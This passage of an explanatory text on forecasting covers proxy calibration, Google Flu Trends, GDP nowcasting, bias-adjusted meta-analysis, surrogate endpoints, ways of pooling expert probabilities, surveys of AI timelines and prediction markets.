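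The prediction also needs an error. Let *σ* be the typical distance of past outcomes from the fitted line, *n* the number of past cases, and *d* the number of standard deviations between the current proxy reading and its past average. Then

variance of the prediction error = *σ*² × (1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/(*n* − 1))

A forecast from a line fitted to past cases is uncertain because individual cases scatter around the line and because the line's height and slope are estimates. If the scatter has standard deviation *σ*, then with ten past cases the prediction error is 1.05*σ* for an average reading but 1.45*σ* for a reading three standard deviations from the average. Forecasts of unprecedented events often start from unprecedented readings, where the fitted line is least certain.

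The formula assumes that the relationship between proxy and outcome stays the same. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known case in which that relationship changed. It used web searches to estimate the percentage of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculates this figure from surveillance reports but publishes it about two weeks late. At first, Google's estimates tracked the official figures closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 across nine regions in the 2007–08 season, which its engineers had not used to build the model.

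Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 official data points on flu. With that many terms, some will match by chance. If the data points were independent, the best of 50 million irrelevant terms would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with them. But flu figures are similar in neighbouring weeks and rise and fall once a year, so they contain much less information than 1,152 independent points would. If they were equivalent to only ten independent observations, the best irrelevant term would have a correlation of about 0.99. Searches about high school basketball matched well because its season overlaps with flu season, and the engineers removed such terms by hand. The remaining terms still partly tracked winter rather than flu. The model missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season, and Google then updated it.

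The updated version of Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science*, reports that the model's estimates were more than double the CDC's by February 2013. The article argues that changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than the one many people blamed, news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu. It argues that news coverage can't explain two years of overestimates, because earlier flu scares had not caused similar errors. Google said in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published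 the 45 search terms in the model.

A high correlation would not have revealed this problem, because a proxy that always reads exactly twice the true value still has a correlation of 1 with it.

Projecting forward from the CDC's delayed figures and the usual seasonal pattern gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends, which used search data. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, about a quarter lower than the CDC-based projection. The search data therefore improved the forecast even though they were too biased to use alone.

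The combined model worked because it also included the proxy's recent errors, which tended to persist from week to week. Suppose the search-based estimate is 6% this week. Two weeks ago it was 5%, but the official figure for that week, now published, is 3%, so the estimate was 2 points too high. If 80% of an error typically remains after two weeks, the corrected estimate for this week is 6 − 0.8 × 2, or 4.4%. A one-off event provides no recent errors to correct with, so if the relationship between the proxy and the outcome has changed, the forecaster finds out only after the event.

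### Inferring one quantity from many series

Economists forecasting gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, have hundreds of possible proxies but only four outcomes a year. Surveys, job counts and factory data appear throughout a quarter, while the first official GDP figure comes out about a month after the quarter ends. A nowcast is an estimate of GDP growth in the current quarter.

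A regression of GDP on 200 series would have more coefficients than reliable data to estimate them. A dynamic factor model avoids this by assuming that a few latent variables, called factors, cause most of the movement that the series have in common. With a single factor, the model is

indicator = its own average + loading × factor + noise

factor this month = *c* × factor last month + shock

GDP growth = *a* + *b* × factor

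The first two equations resemble Jackman's model of Australian polls. The main difference is the loading, which lets each series respond to the factor by its own amount and in its own units. Only the last equation uses GDP, so the few past GDP figures are needed to estimate just two numbers, *a* and *b*. Researchers use related models to put AI benchmarks on one scale.

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, applied a two-factor version to about 200 US series. They first estimated the factors and loadings from the months for which every series was complete, using principal components (the weighted combinations of series that account for most of the variation). They then updated the factors with the newest data, which has a "jagged edge" because some series are always more up to date than others. The model treats a missing figure as a measurement with infinite noise, which gives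 it zero weight.

Each new release changes the nowcast by an amount that depends on how surprising it is:

change in nowcast = weight × (published figure − figure the model expected)

Suppose one unit of the factor corresponds to one point of GDP growth, and the current estimate has a standard deviation of one point. A business survey and a factory-output series both rise by two units for each unit of the factor, and both have noise with a standard deviation of two. The survey is published first.

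| Release | Expected | Published | Surprise | Weight | Change in nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey | 0 | +3 | 3 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Factory output | +1.5 | +3 | 1.5 | 0.17 | +0.25 |

The survey and factory output are equally informative, but factory output, which comes out second, moves the nowcast only a third as much. The survey has already raised the model's forecast of output, so the surprise is smaller. It has also reduced the uncertainty about the factor, so the model gives that surprise less weight. If factory output had come out first, it would have had the larger effect.

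Industrial production is closely related to GDP, but it did nothing to reduce the uncertainty of Giannone and colleagues' GDP nowcast because it arrives late. A survey of businesses by the Philadelphia Fed, the first release to cover the current month, had one of the largest effects. In their test on 1995 to 2004, the model was less accurate than a constant-growth forecast until the jobs report came out in the second month of the quarter. For quarters after the current one, neither the model nor a panel of professional forecasters did better than constant growth. The test was slightly too easy because it used data as revised by March 2005 instead of the figures available at the time.

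The New York Fed launched a model of this kind in April 2016. The model had forecast 184,600 new jobs for March, and the official figure was 215,000, a surprise of 30,400. Each thousand jobs of surprise had a weight of 0.000098 percentage points of GDP growth, so the release raised the nowcast by 0.003 points, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the bank's research blog. A surprise of a million jobs would have raised it by about 0.1 points at that weight.

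The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model also updates after each release, but it forecasts the components of GDP and combines them much as the official statisticians do. A February 2026 update, reprinted in investingLive's *The Atlanta Fed GDPNow growth estimate for Q1 dipped to 3.0%* (2026), lowered estimated growth in private investment from 8.5% to 7.9% and in government spending from 1.6% to 1.5%. Estimated total growth fell only from 3.1% to 3.0%, because investment makes up less than a fifth of GDP.

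The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) estimate of U.S. GDP growth for the fourth quarter of 2026 was 2.9% on November 25, with no adjustments based on judgement. EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that the estimate rose to 3.1% on December 1, after starting at 3.2% in late October and peaking at 3.7%.

Such small movements can give a false impression of precision. The table compares the model's last estimate for two recent quarters with the official figures.

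| Quarter | Last GDPNow estimate | First official figure | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

ConsumerAffairs' *The economy may be in better shape than predicted* reported that in January 2026, GDPNow estimated growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at about 5.4%. The model's final estimate was 3.0%. Economists did no better, as their forecasts also averaged 3.0% just before the first official figure, according to investingLive (2026). This suggests that the indicators caused the same error in the model's estimate and the economists' forecasts.

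The official growth figure is an estimate, and statisticians revise it. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA DataBank* (2026) reports that the last revision for the fourth quarter of 2025 came mainly from investment in wholesale trade. For the third quarter of 2026, GDPNow almost matched the first official figure but was a percentage point below the second. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the upward revision to higher consumer spending and business investment. Someone forecasting whether growth will exceed 4% therefore has to say which official figure will settle the question.

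Factor models also depend on past relationships between series. The pandemic caused such extreme movements in the data that the New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues relaunched it with methods that handle volatile data better, as described in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (2023).

### Adjusting each study before pooling

Sometimes there are no past outcomes to calibrate against. A health agency deciding whether to recommend a treatment may have a dozen studies, some badly designed and others on different patients or doses, and it will never observe the true effect. Keeping only the best studies discards information and treats the remaining ones as perfect.

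Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, keep almost all the studies and adjust each one. They first write down the target question, including the population, treatments and outcome. For each study, they imagine an ideal version with the same question but no design flaws. The difference between the real study and its ideal version is internal bias, which can arise when, for example, the treated patients were healthier to begin with. The difference between the ideal version and the target question is external bias, which can arise when the study used another population or dose.

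Assessors then judge how large each bias might be. For a possible flaw, they consider what effect it would create if the treatment did nothing, and give a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as not. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people are better at judging moderately likely ranges than nearly certain ones. Treating it as one standard deviation on each side of the average gives a distribution for every bias. If the biases are independent, the adjustment is

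adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected total bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of internal bias + variance of external bias

When the studies still disagree by more than these variances imply, the model adds a further term for the unexplained differences.

The second equation limits how much a large but flawed study can contribute. The table shows a study's value after adjustment as the number of deaths (or other rare events) per group that an unbiased study would need for the same precision. The bias is equally likely to favour either treatment. A range of 0.9 means that bias could make a useless treatment appear to reduce the risk by about 10%, or make the comparison treatment appear to do so.

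| 67% range for the bias | Worth of a study with 10 events per group | Worth of a study with 1,000 events per group |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 153 |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

With a possible bias of 30%, the study with a hundred times as many events is only about two and a half times as informative as the small one.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on injections of anti-D immunoglobulin, a blood product, for Rhesus-negative pregnant women. A Rhesus-negative woman carrying a Rhesus-positive baby can become sensitised, developing antibodies that may harm her next baby. A UK review found 11 studies, only one of them a randomised trial. The official guidance relied mainly on the two studies closest to UK practice.

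In another study, from Sweden, 2 of 529 treated women became sensitised, compared with 10 of 645 untreated women. Most of the untreated women came from an earlier period, so other changes in care could explain part of the difference. The estimated log odds ratio was −1.42, with a variance of 0.60. The assessors expected a bias of about −0.48, with a variance of 0.50, which alone would make a useless injection appear to cut the odds of sensitisation by 38%. Subtracting the expected bias gives an adjusted effect of −1.42 + 0.48 = −0.94, and adding the two variances gives 1.10.

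The next table converts these results to odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and smaller numbers mean more benefit. The row for all biases also includes biases that scale with the treatment's effect. For example, a different dose exaggerates or reduces a real benefit but can't create one if the treatment does nothing.

| Adjustment | Swedish study | Eight studies combined |
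|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 (0.05–1.10) | 0.28 (0.17–0.46) |
| Biases unrelated to the size of the effect | 0.39 (0.05–3.04) | 0.29 (0.14–0.57) |
| All biases | 0.37 (0.03–4.68) | 0.25 (0.11–0.56) |

The combined estimate hardly changed, but its variance almost tripled. The evidence for the injections remained strong. The adjustment had its largest overall effect on the two studies on which the official guidance was based, which were large and relevant but had design flaws.

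After adjustment, the studies no longer disagreed by more than their stated uncertainty. This only weakly supports the assessors' judgements, because wide enough ranges can make any set of studies look consistent. The four assessors were the paper's own authors, but their separate judgements gave similar combined odds ratios, from 0.25 to 0.31. Turner and colleagues also treated biases in different studies as independent, though they acknowledge that these biases, like polling errors, probably tend to go in the same direction. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than they reported.

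A study can get almost no weight if its question is very different from the one being forecast. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* applied the method to studies of diet and body fat. An assessor who thought that studies of adults were irrelevant to a question about children would give them a very wide range, which effectively removes them from the average. A smaller difference, such as following people for 18 months instead of two years, might need a range of only 0.9 to 1.

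*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a simpler way of discounting data, by Spiegelhalter and Best, that needs fewer judgements. It assigns quality weights by study design alone, with 1 for randomised trials, 0.5 for registry studies and 0.2 for case series. In their model, the weight is the variance of external bias divided by the combined variance of external and internal bias. A weight of 0.2 therefore assumes that internal bias has four times the variance of external bias.

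A power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, discounts old data by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. The likelihood measures how well each possible value of the target explains the data. For normally distributed data, a power of 0.2 has the same effect as keeping one-fifth of the observations, so 1,000 events count as 200 and 10 count as 2. Turner and colleagues' method, with a range of 0.7, counts the same two datasets as about 15 and 6 events. A fixed power gives too much weight to large biased studies and too little to small ones. It also leaves each study's estimate unchanged, so it can't correct a bias whose direction is known.

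### When can a proxy stand in for the outcome?

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years, while one that measures blood pressure or tumour size can finish much sooner. A measurement used in place of the outcome is called a surrogate endpoint.

Irregular heartbeats once looked like a good surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed the extra beats. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they saved lives.

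Before the main comparison, the CAST researchers gave patients the drugs to see whether they reduced extra heartbeats. Only patients whose extra beats were largely suppressed could continue, so everyone in the main trial had responded well on the proxy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, which means the drugs had more than doubled the death rate.

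Extra beats were correlated with death, but the correlation didn't show what would happen if a drug suppressed the beats. A damaged heart can cause both, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, which can trigger a fatal rhythm.

The following invented numbers show how a proxy can predict death in every group and still give the wrong answer about a drug.

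| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 90% | 20% |
| Death rate among them | 8% | 13% |
| Death rate among the other patients | 4% | 9% |
| Overall death rate | 7.6% | 9.8% |

Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die whether or not they take the drug. A forecaster who knew only the death rates of untreated patients would predict that treatment lowers the overall rate to 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4, or 4.8%. The rate instead rises to 9.8%, because the drug adds five percentage points to everyone's risk through an effect that the proxy doesn't measure.

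In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to avoid this. A trial that finds no effect on the surrogate should imply no effect on the true outcome, and the reverse. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the treatment affects the true outcome;
- the surrogate predicts the true outcome;
- among patients with the same value of the surrogate, treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

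The hypothetical drug fails the last criterion, which is the hardest to meet. Among patients without frequent extra beats, 9% of those treated die, compared with 4% of those untreated.

The last criterion requires the treatment's coefficient to be zero in a regression of the outcome on both the surrogate and the treatment. Researchers can never confirm that it is exactly zero, and a small trial may find no significant remaining effect because it has too few deaths. The test also needs a trial that measured the true outcome, so it can validate a surrogate only for treatments whose effects are already known. The surrogate may not be valid for a new drug, which may have a side effect that the earlier ones lacked.

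A more useful test treats each trial as one data point. Researchers take many trials that measured both endpoints and use regression to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. This is proxy calibration again, and the same error formula applies, so a handful of past trials gives a wide prediction interval for a new one. The trials also have to test similar interventions. Twenty trials of one class of drug provide little evidence about a drug that works differently.

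These criteria can be stricter than necessary for a forecaster who only wants to predict. Extra heartbeats would still help an insurer estimate an untreated patient's risk, because the insurer isn't trying to change the heartbeats. A proxy needs to pass a test like Prentice's when someone has intervened on it or may do so before the event.

### When people act on the proxy

Once a proxy affects money or reputation, people have a reason to change it directly. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

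Suppose half the variation in pupils' test scores reflects skill and half reflects practice with the test's format. In past data, pupils who scored ten points higher were on average five points more skilled. Every school then adds the same amount of format practice, and all scores rise by ten points. The old calibration predicts a five-point rise in skill, but skill hasn't changed. The correlation between scores and skill among pupils is also unchanged, so rechecking it would not reveal the error. AI developers can cause the same problem by training a system on tasks that resemble a benchmark.

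Changes that make the data less reliable for forecasting can be accidental or deliberate. Google altered its search engine to serve users and advertisers, and this probably broke the calibration of its flu estimates unintentionally. Political campaigns and companies have deliberately made their candidates or products trend on Twitter because they knew news media were watching. The incentive to manipulate such a signal grows as more people rely on it.

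A forecaster can check for the risk of manipulation before the event by finding out who is able to move the proxy, what they would gain, and whether they could do it without changing the outcome. A sudden rise in a proxy that is easy to manipulate should count for less, especially if related measurements haven't risen too. It also helps to combine proxies that different people control, because manipulating one then leaves the others unchanged.

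## How should expert surveys and probability forecasts be combined?

When no proxy is good enough, forecasters often ask experts. Their answers may be probabilities, which are harder to combine than polls because nobody observes the true probability of a one-off event, only whether it happened.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose three experts give an event chances of 5%, 20% and 60%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 28%.

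Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The three odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197, its cube root is 0.27, and odds of 0.27 correspond to a probability of 0.27/1.27, or 21%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) gives the same answer.

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. The log-odds of the 21% forecast are −1.31. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.96, or a probability of 12%.

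Rules for combining forecasts differ most when someone gives a very small or very large probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% for both pairs, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity to extreme forecasts is an advantage if the person who answered 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, and a drawback if they were overconfident.

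### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is right when the experts rely on competing theories, exactly one theory is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct. The chance of the event is then one-third of 5% plus one-third of 20% plus one-third of 60%.

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) compares pooling rules by the consistency conditions they satisfy. Arithmetic averaging keeps sums consistent. If experts give separate chances that an event will first happen in 2027 or in 2028, averaging each year's chances and adding the results gives the same answer as averaging their chances for the two years together. Geometric pooling generally fails this condition, but it handles new evidence consistently. If the evidence triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds also triple.

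| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 54% | 46% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 45% | 45% |

With the arithmetic mean, the forecast depends on whether the experts heard the news before or after someone pooled their answers.

The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when experts have the same evidence and their log-odds differ only through random error, which averaging reduces. Extremizing assumes that each expert also knows something the others don't. If the three experts all started from 50% and then saw separate evidence, the log-odds of someone who had seen all of it would be the sum of theirs, which is the same as extremizing their average by a factor of three. Extremizing addresses the problem Wallis described, that an average gives too little weight to private signals.

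*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää et al., 2014) assumes that each expert's log-odds are shrunk toward zero by a common factor and also contain random error. Under that assumption, the best pooled forecast is the geometric mean of the experts' odds, extremized enough to undo the shrinkage.

Extremizing away from 50% is a mistake if the experts started from a different probability. For a rare event, they might have started from a base rate of 10%. An average forecast of 21% then means that their evidence raised their estimates, so the forecaster should raise the pooled forecast, moving it further from 10%.

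| Evidence behind the forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% | Factor | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All shared | 1 | 21% |
| Partly private, starting from 50% | 1.5 | 12% |
| All private, starting from 50% | 3 | 2% |
| Partly private, starting from 10% | 1.5 | 30% |

The value in the last row is more than twice the value in the second, although both use the same answers and the same factor. For an unprecedented event, people may not even agree on what the starting point was.

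### How the rules do on real questions

Satopää and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives, including simple averages.

In 2021, the researcher Jaime Sevilla argued for the geometric mean of odds. A forecaster writing as Simon M then compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the versions in the table give recent forecasts more weight. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and lower is better for both scores.

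| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.393 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.117 | 0.371 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.387 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean on both scores, by about 4% and 6%. Strong extremizing barely improved the Brier score and lost most of the gain on the log score. If a forecaster says 1% instead of 12% and the event happens, the Brier penalty rises from 0.77 to 0.98, but the log penalty more than doubles, from 2.1 to 4.6.

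A forecaster can tune the factor when hundreds of similar questions have resolved, but very few questions about AI capability thresholds have. Using a factor tuned on geopolitical questions would mean assuming that AI experts share about as much evidence as geopolitical forecasters did. AI experts may share more, since most of them read the same benchmark results, so a factor close to 1 is safer.

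### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives experts unequal weights before the event happens. Risk analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. The analyst first asks each expert a set of questions, often about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

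These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The next table shows the score for ten questions, with the misses split evenly between the two outer bins.

| True values outside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
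|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

A second score measures how informative the answers are, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of about three, so the weights depend largely on calibration. The model then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

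Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that had used the method. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. In a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with some of the questions and scored the result on the others. Performance weights still won in 26 studies. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, performance weights would win in 26 or more of the 33 studies about once in 1,500 tries.

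This seems to conflict with the forecast combination puzzle. But experts' calibration often differs enormously, which favours unequal weights, and each expert in these studies answered several test questions.

Even the fairer test used only further test questions. The quantity the experts were hired to estimate usually remained unknown, and estimating it may be a very different task. An expert who can give sensible ranges for last year's benchmark scores has shown some skill at judging their own uncertainty, which probably carries over to other questions. It is less clear that they know when an unprecedented capability will arrive.

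Luck also affects the weights. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so perfectly calibrated experts will get scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Two equally good experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.3, and the model would give the first about three times the weight of the second. The method is therefore better at removing very overconfident experts than at ranking good ones.

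### Two surveys of AI timelines

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about future progress since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,052 (10%) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people invited by mistake.

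*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) monthly surveys of the same panel. The panel includes experts, such as computer scientists and economists, members of the general public, and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's 2026 results on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

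| | AI Impacts | FRI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | December 2024 | April 20 to May 11, 2026 |
| Sample | Published AI researchers | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters |
| Event | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Most panellists agree that AGI exists |
| Condition | Science continues without disruption | The event happens before 2100 |
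| Median date | 2042 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run. A footnote in the same post instead describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so a system could meet one definition years before the other.

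FRI's date looks earlier than the equivalent AI Impacts date would because FRI's question assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation for FRI's other dates gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% at around 2057. This conversion is rough because it multiplies medians of separate answers, but it suggests that the gap between the two surveys is closer to 15 years than to eight.

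The definitions don't readily explain this gap. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. That should take longer than reaching FRI's milestone, yet the AI Impacts date is earlier, possibly because FRI's event requires most of a panel to agree that AGI exists, which might happen years after the capability arrives. The samples also differ. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Since FRI's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do, including more of those companies' staff might well have made the AI Impacts date earlier still.

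Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. Suppose every panellist predicts that 30% of the panel will say in 2030 that progress has been rapid. They might all be certain that progress will be moderate and that 30% of their colleagues will describe it wrongly, so the forecast shouldn't be reported as a 30% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised an earlier report after an error involving a question of this type.

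Repeated surveys make changes in opinion easier to follow. FRI could compare the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both its first and eighth waves, so a change in their answers couldn't come from a change in the sample. The AI Impacts date moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But the largest drop came in 2023, when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so some of that drop could reflect who was asked.

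People who decline to answer may also bias the results. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the topic vaguely in the invitation. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and as a group they expected human-level AI earlier. Correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier. But AI Impacts could check only characteristics it could look up, and as with election polls, people's willingness to answer may be related to what their answers would be.

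### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks some respondents when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. In the 2024 answers, however, respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence for 2042 and full automation for 2098, 56 years later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts says it is unclear why the difference is so large. "Every occupation" may lead people to imagine robot surgeons, or the laws and customs that would keep people in their jobs, even though the question is only about what machines could do.

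The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks half of respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and the other half for the probability that it happens by a given year. Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 answers show the effect for high-level machine intelligence.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years |
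| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |

Researchers asked for a date put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 40 years away. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. The framing effect is usually smaller after fitting curves and combining answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10 to 15 years.

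Neither wording is clearly right. A forecaster can average over the wordings, as long as the result also reflects how much the answers to them differ. A forecaster who chose one after seeing the answers could justify almost any headline. Adamczewski found that people had cited the earlier, task-based date far more often than the date for occupations.

### Why a median date is not a forecast

AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers in the 2023 survey to get that person's probability for every year, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because in nearly every year many of the fitted probabilities were practically 0 or 1, and a single 0 makes the combined probability 0 even if everyone else's probability is 50%.

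Capping extreme answers avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. If nine people say 50% and one says 0%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled forecast of 39%, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 28%. The arithmetic mean is about 45% in both cases.

Averaging dates also fails, because a date can be arbitrarily far in the future. The mean answer for when full automation would reach a 50% chance was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski chose the median, partly because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. He was very unsure that it was better than averaging probabilities. The table compares his method with the earlier one on the 2023 answers.

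| Event and pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" gives only one point on the probability curve. Someone planning safeguards needs the chance that it comes much earlier, and the same respondents gave a 20% chance by 2031 on the task question. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting at least two points, such as the 20% and 80% dates.

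The experts also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. In the combined version, the middle half of estimates for full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048 ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a pooled figure around the middle would match almost nobody's view.

A combined forecast of one defined event requires everyone to answer about the same event under the same conditions. The 2073 date in the table combines answers to two questions, and combining FRI's 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 would mix answers to even more questions. No outcome could show whether such an average was right. A usable question specifies the system's required performance, the test, the deadline and who judges the result.

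The pooling rule matters even when everyone answers the same question. Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports a mean answer of 18.2% across three versions of the question, while the median for the general version was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. That doubling could overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so if a few of them had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

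### Prediction markets as pooled judgement

A prediction market combines people's probability estimates through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 74 cents implies roughly a 74% chance. Traders who think the price is too low buy, and those who think it is too high sell. Their trades shift the price until buying and selling balance.

With some simplifying assumptions, if all traders bet the amount that maximises the long-run growth of their money, the price is the arithmetic mean of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. Three equally rich traders with beliefs of 5%, 20% and 60% would produce a price of 28 cents. If the event then didn't happen, the most sceptical trader's share of the money would rise from 33% to 44%. The market therefore changes its weights according to results, a little like Cooke's model.

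The money a trader bets is an imperfect measure of what they know, and some traders bet to insure themselves against a loss, whatever they think will happen. But informed traders have a strong incentive to correct a wrong price. The statistician Harry Crane says in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) that a small group of sophisticated traders seems to provide much of the capital and corrects prices using polls and other data. The same article cites research by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a Washington nonprofit, which found that relatively small bets can move political markets.

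Traders can also all make the same mistake. Market prices implied only a 20% chance that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, would be re-elected in October 2026, and he won. Joshua Clinton, a political scientist who studies these markets, suggested that sophisticated traders had over-corrected for polls that often underestimate right-wing candidates. We can't tell from one result whether 20% was wrong, but his explanation is consistent with the risk of correcting for the previous election's polling error.

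Even accurate markets are difficult to combine with models that traders read. FiftyPlusOne calls the problem a "poisonous logical circularity". For example, a model's own data might imply a 60% chance while traders' other information implies 40%. If the modeller gives the market price a weight of 30% and traders give the model a weight of 50%, each forecast depends partly on the other.

| | Model | Market |
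|---|---|---|
| Traders ignore the model | 54% | 40% |
| Traders and model use each other | 56% | 48% |

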